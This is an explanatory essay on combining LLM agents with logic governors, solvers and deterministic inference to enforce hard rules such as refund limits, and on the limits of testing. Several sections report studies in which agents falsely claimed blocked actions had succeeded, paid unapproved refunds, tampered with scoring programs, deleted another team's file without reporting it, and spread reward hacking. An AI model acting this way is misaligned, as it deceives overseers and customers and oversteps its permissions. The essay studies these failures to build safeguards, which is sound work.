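# Combining language models with logic components to obtain reliable guarantees

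## The proposal to put logic in charge of a language model

Several research groups have proposed that a logic component, rather than the language model, should enforce the rules that an AI system must never break. A large language model (LLM) is the neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes the model as a function that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The chatbot's software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and feeds the whole text back into the model, repeating this until it picks a special token that ends the reply. No step in this loop looks up a rule and applies it, so a rule can influence the reply only by shifting the probabilities.

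Many companies now use LLMs as agents, which act through tools such as a customer database or a payment system. At each step, the model writes either a message or a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model continues from. An agent's mistakes can therefore include wrong payments as well as wrong text.

### One rule, written twice

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rule for a commercial agent: "refunds above $50 require approval." Companies usually impose such a rule by writing it into the prompt, the instructions they place ahead of the conversation. The probabilities of the next token then depend on the rule as well as the other instructions, the customer's messages and the results of earlier tool requests. The rule probably makes an unapproved refund of $80 much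 less likely, but it does not reduce the probability to zero.

The same rule can also be written as a formula, a statement that is true or false once its variables have values. This formula needs only two variables: *amount*, a number of dollars, and *approved*, which is true or false.

$$\text{amount} > 50 \;\rightarrow\; \text{approved}$$

The arrow means "implies". The formula is false only when the amount is above $50 and nobody has approved the refund. A refund of $30 satisfies it with or without approval, and so does an approved refund of $80. A program can evaluate the formula in one line of code, and it always returns the same result for the same amount and approval status.

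Evaluation requires that both values are known. A solver is a program for a harder task: it decides whether any values exist that make a whole set of formulas true together. Suppose the company also promises customers of five years' standing an immediate refund of up to $100, with no approval. Someone can then give the solver both rules and ask whether there is a refund that the promise allows and the approval rule forbids. The solver would answer with a concrete case, say a refund of $80, no approval and a customer of six years. Such a case is called a counterexample. If no such refund existed, the solver would report that too, and its answer would cover every possible refund and not just the ones that somebody thought to try. (Solvers that handle numbers as well as true and false go by the name of SMT solvers.)

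### Replacing the model or governing it

The more radical version of the proposal replaces the LLM with a deterministic language model, a term with no settled technical definition. This model would interpret the customer's message and compose the answer by fixed rules instead of probabilities. "Deterministic" only means that the same input always gives the same output. A deterministic program can still be wrong, for example by paying every refund that customers request, whether or not they are owed it.

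Putting logic in charge limits the range of problems the system can handle. *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2025) describes symbolic methods as correct on all the problems they can take on but limited in scope, and transformers, the networks underlying current LLMs, as correct on many problems and unlimited in scope. For example, customers phrase refund requests in thousands of ways, and a system of fixed rules can handle only the phrasings its rules cover.

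The milder version keeps the LLM and adds a logic governor, a rule-based component outside the model that has final control over what the model may output or do. Together they form a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with a component that works by explicit symbols and rules. *SafeRun* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example for people who want a running plan, in which an LLM interprets the runner's request and a deterministic solver enforces the hard safety limits. Across five LLMs, the combination reached a safety score of 100%, compared with an average of 79.1% for prompting alone. A perfect score is expected if the score counts the same limits that the solver enforces, so the 79.1% is probably more informative.

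A governor can act at three points:

- **During generation.** The governor blocks each token that would make a violation unavoidable. If the model has begun to write a request for an unapproved refund, the governor leaves open only those digits that keep the amount at $50 or below. Van den Broeck gives a general form of this: any token after which the constraint could no longer hold gets probability zero.
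- **On a finished answer.** The model writes its whole reply, for instance a promise of $80 by tomorrow, and a checker compares the claims in it with the rule and the records before the customer sees it.
- **Before an action.** The model may write what it likes, but its request to the payment system passes through a check, and the check refuses an unapproved $80.

The choice matters because a governor at one point leaves the others unchecked. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) put a gateway between 19 models and a simulated company's software, and the gateway blocked every attempt to change a record. The most common violation, in 290 of 2,304 answered runs, was a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the model then told the customer or a colleague that the change had gone through.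 A check on the payment system would likewise stop the $80 from leaving the account but would not stop an email announcing it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a governor comes down to this:

1. Whether an LLM obeys a rule is a matter of probability.
2. Some rules allow no violations, not even rare ones.
3. A logic component that has a correct formula and correct facts lets no violation through.
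4. People can write the rules that matter as formulas, and can supply the facts that those formulas mention.

Logic, rather than the model, should therefore enforce such rules. Hong and colleagues argue for this in agents with a fixed range of business tasks. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for it wherever people can specify hard constraints, checking a solution takes little work compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences.

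There is strong evidence that a language model's obedience is probabilistic. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open models queues of ten requests to approve refunds, delete files or remove software packages. In the refund queues, one request exceeded the approval limit and lacked a manager's approval. In half of the runs, an earlier refund was also large but had a named manager's approval, so it was correct to pay it. After paying that refund, the models were more likely to pay the unapproved one too. Across all three kinds of task, the worst-affected model (Nemotron-3.5-Lightning) went from 84 violations in 1,536 runs to 813, and the least affected went from none to 4. The task prompt did not spell out the restriction, so the experiment does not quite measure disobedience to a written instruction, but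 it shows that the chance of a violation can rise sharply after a series of correct decisions.

Small chances also add up. If each request carries a probability $p$ of a violation and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one violation in $N$ requests is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p$ at 5%, this passes one half at the fourteenth request. Tian and colleagues note that the formula overstates the risk when $p$ is an average over items with different rates, so they also measured the risk by sending the same forbidden request ten times in fresh sessions, without trying to attack the system. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning complied at least once in about 75% of cases after a correct precedent, and in about 18% without one.

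*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow written rules, using 97 simulated office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking one. When the user stated the rule in the instruction, 12 open models broke it in 4.7% of runs on average, and in 8.5% when the software also pressed them to keep going until the job was done. When the same rule was in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2% of runs without that pressure and 43.6% with it. Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in a tool result, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the higher rates. Sadon and colleagues tested 19 models, including some of the strongest on the market, and found a violation in 40% of answered runs overall and in 22 to 24% for the four best models. Their figures include false statements and cases where planted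 text misled the model. Both benchmarks were designed to tempt the models, so none of these percentages are error rates for everyday work.

People who expect better models to suffice can point to the differences between models in the same data. The best model that Lee and colleagues tested, GLM 5.3, broke document rules in 1.0% of runs even under pressure to finish, while the worst did so in 89.7%. *Prompt engineering is dead*, a blog post by the developers' service exe.dev, holds that models used to be lax about rules and now do exactly what they are told, which is too strong as a general claim. In *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), the least safe of the compared setups gave GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model than the alternative, extra task skills and a safety constraint stated only in words. Still, such progress does not really contradict the first premise. It makes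 $p$ smaller, and the dispute is then about whether a small $p$ is good enough.

How much a rare violation matters depends on the rule. A company that handles 10,000 refund requests a day, with violations in 0.1% of them, would pay about ten unapproved refunds daily. It might well accept that, since each costs a known sum and some of the money can be recovered. Deleting a file that a court has ordered the company to keep is more serious, because nobody can undo it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, generally favours good judgment over strict rules, but it says that clear rules make most sense when errors are severe enough for predictability to become critical. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour. These constraints fit the second premise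 but not the conclusion, because they are absolute but addressed to the model itself, so compliance still depends on training. A three-line personal instruction file for coding agents, described on exe.dev, takes a similar approach. Its first line forbids the agent ever to push code, that is, to send its changes to a shared repository.

The claim about the logic component is close to true by definition, because it assumes a correct formula and correct facts. A governor that refuses every refund would also satisfy it, but would be useless. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, therefore require a guard to block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They prove that, for a model able to produce any finite text, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can always determine whether an output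 violates it. The refund rule is decidable, since checking it only requires comparing one number with 50 and reading one yes-or-no value. A ban on programs that would do damage when run is not decidable, and any guard that catches all such programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones. The theorem does not show how often a guard errs in practice. The paper also proves that a monitor that sees each action before it happens, and can stop it, can exactly enforce any policy that names the forbidden actions. This is a good reason to check the payment itself rather than the text the model writes about it.

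Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth premise, because the meaning of ordinary language is hard to define exactly. For example, it is unclear whether two $40 refunds for one order count as a refund above $50. Getting reliable facts is a separate problem. When Tian and colleagues gave the models a tool that looked up each item's true status, the misleading precedent no longer had an effect. They add that a system with the true status could block the action directly. A company with a trustworthy record of approvals therefore has little reason to let the model decide, and without such a record the governor has nothing reliable to evaluate.

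### Logical and statistical guarantees

The word "guarantee" has two meanings in this debate. A logical guarantee is a proof that no violation can occur if the stated assumptions hold. For the refund rule, the assumptions would include that the formula matches what the company means, that the approval record is accurate and that every payment passes through the check. A statistical guarantee is an upper bound on how often violations occur, at a stated confidence level, such as "fewer than one in 1,000 requests, with 95% confidence". It requires a way to recognise violations during testing but no formula inside the system, and it holds only for requests like those in the test.

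Kong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single output. If a system is right 99.9% of the time, its user still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong, whereas a check shows whether that answer passes. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) distinguishes external guardrails, which limit what an agent can do whatever the model is disposed to do, from guardrails inside the model, which are useful but guarantee nothing. Neither kind of guarantee is always better. If a formula misstates the rule, a proof about it guarantees the wrong thing every time, and a company may reasonably prefer a well-measured failure rate of one in a million.

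In the blog post *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Vivek Haldar answers critics who object to using LLMs as a kind of compiler, turning plain English into program code, because LLM output is probabilistic. He writes that all of engineering consists of combining unreliable components into reliable systems. Computers already behave unpredictably in many ways, from the timing of memory clean-up to the order in which parallel threads run, and users rarely notice. He argues that developers can likewise build reliable systems from LLMs by using clear specifications, tests, feedback loops and human review.

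This reply seems decisive against the demand for a deterministic language model. A system can be predictable even if one of its parts is not, so nobody has to replace the LLM merely because it works by chance. The reply has much less force against a logic governor. Some of the methods on Haldar's list yield only statistical reliability, and they can be less reliable than expected. Two checks that each miss 1% of violations would together miss one in 10,000 only if their misses were independent, and the same misleading email may well fool two language models. Other methods on the list are themselves logic. Parallel threads run in an unpredictable order, but synchronisation makes the result predictable. A lock, for instance, lets only one thread at a time touch the shared data, with no exceptions. A governor on the payment system would enforce rules on an agent's refunds in the same way.

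## Randomness in language models and the limits of testing

A company that wants to rely on an LLM to follow instructions has to test it, and how much a test proves depends on how the model computes its probabilities and how the software picks a token from them.

### One step of generation

The model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

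$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sum runs over all tokens, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Since $e$ raised to any power is positive, every token gets a probability above zero. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a refund agent has written "Your refund is", and suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only three tokens exist:

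| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pending | 5 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| approved | 4 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| denied | 2 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. Temperature doesn't change the tokens' ranking, so if the model ranks another word above "denied", no temperature will make "denied" the most likely word, even if the company has denied this refund.

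Operators often truncate the distribution before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, "pending" and "approved" together reach 96.5%, so the probability of "denied" falls to exactly zero and the other two rise to 73.1% and 26.9%.

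As Beckers points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, an LLM runs on a deterministic machine, so its draws rely on a pseudo-random number generator. The generator produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed, so an operator who stores the seed can replay every draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that fixing the seed removes only the randomness of sampling, and that the scores can vary too.

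### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no randomness. Yet a commercial model at temperature zero can give two different replies to the same prompt.

The cause starts with computers storing numbers with a limited number of digits and rounding after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to affect the rounded sum, whereas adding 0.1 after the subtraction gives 0.1. The post also reports that adding up eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, after each of 10,000 shuffles, gave 102 different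 totals, all very close to zero.

The operations that an LLM needs to compute its scores do not depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Many engineers had assumed that the order changes because the parallel cores finish at unpredictable moments, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, the results matched to the last bit.

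The batch of requests does change. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in the batch affects how the software divides each long sum among the cores. Dividing a sum differently changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the scores. The server as a whole is strictly deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same results. But a customer controls only their own request, and the traffic from everyone else varies from moment to moment.

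A difference in the last digit usually has no effect. But when the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, it can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The model then continues from a different text, and the two replies can become very different. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this with one fixed prompt and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The experiment ran the prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Four of the five outputs were identical, but the one from the batch of 8 differed from the 58th token on. One prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens.

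*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can significantly change greedy outputs. Models that reason at length before answering are affected most, since an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows. *CoRun* (2026) cites earlier work on hosted models in which the best and worst of several supposedly deterministic runs differed by up to 70% in task score.

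### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size. Its engineers rewrote the GPU programs, or kernels, for the three operations in an LLM that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention and a normalisation step. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the standard software produced 80 different texts in 1,000 greedy replies to one prompt, while the new kernels produced only one. The thread also reports that a job took 42 seconds with the new kernels, about 60% longer than the 26 seconds it took with the standard software.

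Other groups have since reduced this overhead or moved it elsewhere. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs, built the kernels into it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of that version at about 34%.

Averages like this can hide the slowdown when only some requests need deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to run on slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. LLM-42 instead generates text at normal speed, checks it afterwards with a fixed order of computation, and redoes any part that does not match. The amount of extra computation then depends on how much of the traffic needs repeatable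 output. *CoRun* found fixed-order matrix multiplication to be up to 36.2 times slower than the standard kind, and it keeps most of the fast kernels by scheduling and padding the batches. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* examines whether further training can widen the gap between the scores of the two best tokens so that rounding rarely reverses their order.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether and treats variability as essential to how language models work. Part of its objection is practical and fair. A single greedy reply is only one of the many replies a model could give, so a test that uses only that reply can miss a bad answer that is almost as likely. This is a reason to test with sampling switched on, but not a reason for a bank to avoid deterministic inference when it wants to replay a disputed decision exactly.

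Repeatable output is an engineering problem with known solutions, and their overhead is falling. These solutions require the operator to control the server, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may still change the numerical results.

### Repeatable, correct, consistent, predictable

Repeatability is one of four properties that people easily confuse when they call a model reliable. A refund agent is repeatable if it always gives the same reply to the same message. It is correct if it pays the refunds the company owes and no others. It is consistent across rewordings if "I want my money back" and "please refund my order" lead to the same decision. It is predictable on new inputs if someone can tell in advance how it will treat a message that nobody has sent before.

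None of these follows from repeatability. For example, the program that pays every refund has all of them except correctness. A greedy model on fixed-order kernels is repeatable, yet changing one word in the message may reverse its decision. Conversely, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 may word each reply differently and still make the right decision every time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far some of these properties diverge. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture but keep the same task and difficulty. The correct answer may also change, so the variants are slightly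 more than rewordings. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. Gaps between models were also wider on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score (63.0% against 92.4%).

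GPT-6.2 Astra's results are the clearest evidence that repeatability and consistency are separate. Its score fell only from 97.8% to 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times instead of once, but it dropped to 92.4% when the test included the variants. A company that checked this model by repeating each question would have found almost nothing wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

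These figures exaggerate the trouble a text-only agent would have. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of their earlier test models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. On families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

### Does a probability above zero matter?

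Yuan argues in *Constraining Probability with Logic*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, that no amount of training or prompting can exclude a violation. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero as long as the scores are finite. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text has a probability above zero, including one that promises an unapproved refund of $80. Prompting, further training and looking up documents change the scores, but no finite score produces a probability of zero. Yuan concludes that certainty requires hard masking, which blocks invalid tokens outright.

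This is mathematically correct, but it does not establish how large the probability is. Yuan describes a non-zero lower bound that such methods cannot break through, yet softmax sets no particular minimum. A token that scores 40 points below the top one has a probability of at most $e^{-40}$ at a temperature of 1, or about 4 in a billion billion. At those odds, a system that drew a billion tokens a day would pick such a token about once in 650,000 years, which is less often than the hardware faults engineers accept.

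A company worries about all the texts that break the rule, rather than one particular text, and there may be an enormous number of ways to promise someone $80. Their combined probability can be substantial even if each one is very unlikely. The total depends on the model and the prompt, and the fact that softmax probabilities are always positive doesn't help to estimate it.

The premise often fails in practice as well, because a deployed LLM usually cannot produce every text. Top-p and top-k sampling set the probability of most tokens to exactly zero at every step, and greedy decoding leaves only one token. Even plain softmax gives a token a probability of exactly zero when its score is far enough below the top score, because the result is too small for the computer to store.

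These zeros do little to help enforce a rule, though, because truncation removes tokens for being improbable, whether or not they are forbidden. In the refund example above, top-p sampling removed "denied", which may have been the only true answer, and kept "approved". Under greedy decoding with a fixed order of computation, a given customer message leads to a violation either always or never, so the only randomness left is in which messages customers send. Yuan is right that a guarantee needs some connection between the rule and the set of possible outputs, and neither low probabilities nor truncation provides one.

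### Computing the probability without sampling

Sampling many replies to a prompt and counting the violations gives an estimate of how likely a violation is, but it can miss rare ones. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds that are certain to contain the true probability for a single prompt, without sampling. The method needs the model's next-token probabilities and an "oracle", a deterministic program that checks whether a complete reply obeys the rule.

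BEAVER grows a tree of possible replies. Each branch is a piece of text, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At every step the program takes the most probable branch that it has not yet settled. If the text is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds them as new branches. If the text is a complete reply, the oracle classifies it. At any moment, the probability $P$ that the model obeys the rule satisfies

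$$\text{total of replies found to obey} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \text{total of replies found to violate}$$

Suppose the prompt asks whether a customer's refund has gone through, and the correct reply is "No". The first run of the model gives "No" a probability of 0.70 and "Yes" 0.20, with 0.10 spread over everything else. No reply is complete yet, so the bounds are still 0 and 1. BEAVER expands "No", and the second run gives a probability of 0.9 that the reply ends there. The complete reply "No" therefore has a probability of 0.63, the oracle approves it, and the lower bound rises to 0.63. BEAVER expands "Yes" next. If the reply ends there with a probability of 0.95, the complete reply "Yes" has a probability of 0.19, the oracle rejects it, and the upper bound falls to 0.81. After three runs of the model, $P$ must lie between 0.63 and 0.81. The gap of 0.18 is the probability of the branches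 that BEAVER has not settled. The bounds hold whenever the program stops, and more runs can only narrow them.

Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five open models, with 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. They labelled a prompt risky if the model had less than a 90% probability of obeying the rule. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved that 279 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky, while a sampling-based method with the same budget proved it for 34. Insecure code was harder, and for Qwen3-4B, BEAVER found 103 prompts risky and 54 safe but could not decide on the other 143.

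Reply length and loose bounds limit the use of this method to certify a refund agent. The replies in these tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, yet each prompt took about two minutes on the longer tasks, and the number of branches grows quickly with length. The bounds are also too loose for rare events. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the lower and upper bounds averaged 0.684 and 0.908, which leaves 22% of the probability unsettled. Proving that a violation happens less than once in a million replies would require settling all but a millionth. For now, BEAVER is much better at proving that a model is unsafe than at proving that it is safe. It also covers only sampling at a temperature of 1, and outsiders cannot run it on a model whose provider hides the probabilities.

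Each proof also concerns a single prompt. To generalize beyond single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a large adversarial collection and applied ordinary statistics to BEAVER's verdicts. For each of the five models, they could state with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the email-task prompts in the collection were risky.

### What a clean test record proves

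Most companies can only test their agent on a sample of requests and count the failures. Suppose there are none in $n$ independent requests. If each carries a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

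A clean record over 3,000 requests therefore shows that violations occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 requests. A company with 10,000 requests a day would need about 11 million requests without a violation, or three years of traffic, to show that it should expect fewer than one violation a year.

The same calculation applies to failures per hour of operation. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, which aviation demands of its most critical systems, a tester needs about three billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in a 1993 paper on the infeasibility of measuring the reliability of life-critical software. They also rejected the solution of running several independently written programs and comparing their answers. That helps only if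 the programs fail independently, which no feasible experiment can confirm at such low failure rates.

LLMs fail this independence test. Kelly and colleagues describe a family of four spatial reasoning questions in which 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A company that used one of these models to check another would often have got the same wrong answer twice.

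The number $n$ can be misleading too. If a model is fully repeatable, sending it the same request 1,000 times amounts to one test. Sampling makes the repeats slightly more informative, but they still provide no information about other requests. The bound also assumes that future requests resemble the tests, and attackers deliberately send requests that don't. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records a public competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Someone who finds a message that works can send it again, and the average rate no longer applies to those attempts.

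Current violation rates are in any case far above the level at which 3/n would be the main obstacle. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The rates in early December 2026 included these:

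| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom of this table is real, but the exact figures are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. It is wide because there were only 25 scenarios. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios might have a true rate of up to 11%. Rates also depend heavily on the test. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) describes a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on cheating attempts by five older models on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 attempts in 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. Neither set of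 numbers measures how often an agent would pay an unapproved refund, but they suggest that the best models on the market break rules at rates that a few hundred well-chosen tests can detect.

### Small errors in long tasks

A well-known argument, associated with the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, holds that LLMs must become unreliable as their outputs get longer. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and the model can never return, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With 99.9% reliability per token and 1,000 tokens, this gives

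$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

So nearly two thirds of such answers would contain an error. At 10,000 tokens, almost none would be correct.

The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but all errors fall in 1% of the tasks, where the rate is 10%. Then 99% of the 1,000-step tasks contain no errors. If errors are instead spread evenly but the model later corrects nine out of ten, about 90% of 1,000-step tasks end with no uncorrected errors. There is also no fixed error rate per token, since most sentences have many acceptable continuations.

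In Kelly and colleagues' data, models do much better when they write long chains of reasoning before they answer. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on whole families of mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that every extra token adds risk. A model can evidently use additional tokens to catch its own mistakes.

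Yet independence is sometimes a reasonable approximation. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions of a family were independent, the model would get whole families right 77.4% of the time, and it actually did so 80.5% of the time. Failing one question made the model only slightly more likely to fail a similar one, so errors compounded across questions almost as fast as the formula predicts.

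Agents that work together can do worse than the formula predicts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that cheating spreads. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These errors are far from independent, and their total rises because each violation makes the next one more likely.

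Whether an error is permanent depends mostly on what the agent does with it. A wrong intermediate result in a chain of reasoning does no harm if the model corrects it two lines later, but a mistaken $80 payment leaves the account at once. The argument that errors compound is therefore weak for text and fairly strong for long series of irreversible actions. For such actions, the relevant number is the error rate per action after all corrections, which a company has to measure.

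### A multiplier nobody can trust

Predictability on new inputs is the hardest of the four properties to establish by testing. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, illustrates this with an imaginary program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin, without calculating anything. A tester tries 120 multiplications, and all the answers are right. Worden argues that this shows only that the program works in those 120 cases, since any other entry might be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator, by contrast, because it follows a simple method that an engineer can prove works for every pair of numbers. Tests then confirm that the device follows the method.

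He thinks an LLM is in the same position as the table. The only complete theory of it is a list of billions of connection weights, and the only way to use that theory is to run the model on the given input. Passing a test on one prompt therefore gives no assurance about a similar prompt.

This goes too far if taken literally. If the tester picks the 120 multiplications at random from those that users will request, the 3/n bound applies, and we can be 95% confident that the program gets fewer than about 2.5% of the multiplications users request wrong. This conclusion does not depend on a theory of the table. A system with a huge number of parts can also follow simple laws. A litre of gas has far more molecules than any LLM has weights, yet a short equation relates its pressure to its temperature. Nobody has found such an equation for the behaviour of LLMs, but this does not establish Worden's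 claim that a manageable theory is impossible.

The evidence supports him on the narrower point about inputs close to the tests. Across the 12 best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, in 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure, the model failed on exactly one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. A tester who had tried only those three would have had no warning. Some of the errors follow a pattern. In 8% of the wrong answers, for instance, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail the researchers had changed. But the pattern is easier to see after the errors occur than to use for predicting them.

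Reading a model's reasoning does not solve the problem either. Wadhwa and colleagues had two reasoning models draft code in their chains of thought, then checked the final answers with BEAVER. Even when the draft was secure, the final answer was provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

Worden proposes that engineers stop seeking a theory of the network and enclose it in a component that they understand and that has a veto. The veto makes a safety argument possible, because engineers can then predict and test the system as a whole. One of his examples from ordinary engineering is the steam locomotive, a complicated machine with the simple property that it runs on rails, so a safety engineer does not have to consider what it would do in a field or on a beach. A check on refund payments could give an agent a comparably simple property, since the check's effect is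 clear for every amount. Worden wants the enclosing component to cover much more than payments and to predict how an AI system's actions would affect people, societies and the physical world. He holds that engineers must build it from explicit symbols or conventional software, because otherwise nobody could prove anything about it.

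## Language systems built entirely from rules

Worden would put explicit symbols around the neural network. A more radical design uses explicit symbols for everything, including reading and writing English. This is a deterministic language model in the strict sense, but the term has no agreed definition, and a vendor could also apply it to an LLM that always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

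A language system built entirely from rules answers a question in stages. Suppose a customer asks, "Was refund 17 approved?" A parser looks up each word in a dictionary and uses a grammar to work out how the words fit together, producing a parse, usually drawn as a tree. Semantic rules then turn the parse into a logical form, here the formula approved(refund17). An inference engine searches the stored facts for this formula or tries to derive it. If the stored facts show only that a manager signed refund 17, the engine can derive the formula using a stored rule that a manager's signature counts as approval. Finally, a template turns the result into an English reply.

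If the answer is wrong, an engineer can trace the mistake to a dictionary entry, a grammar rule, a fact or an inference rule and correct it there, which nobody can do with the weights of an LLM. The engineer also has to settle questions that a customer never sees. For example, if the records contain nothing about an approval, the engine cannot derive the formula, and a rule must determine whether the program answers "no" or "I don't know".

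### The meaning of one sentence

In the early 1970s the logician Richard Montague showed, for fragments of English, how to compute the logical form of a sentence from its parse. His method is compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. The sentence "every refund above $50 is approved" needs four dictionary entries:

| Expression | Meaning | In words |
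|---|---|---|
| refund | λx. refund(x) | takes a thing and returns true if it is a refund |
| above $50 | λP. λx. P(x) ∧ amount(x) > 50 | takes a property and adds a condition on the amount |
| every | λP. λQ. ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) | takes two properties and returns true if everything with the first also has the second |
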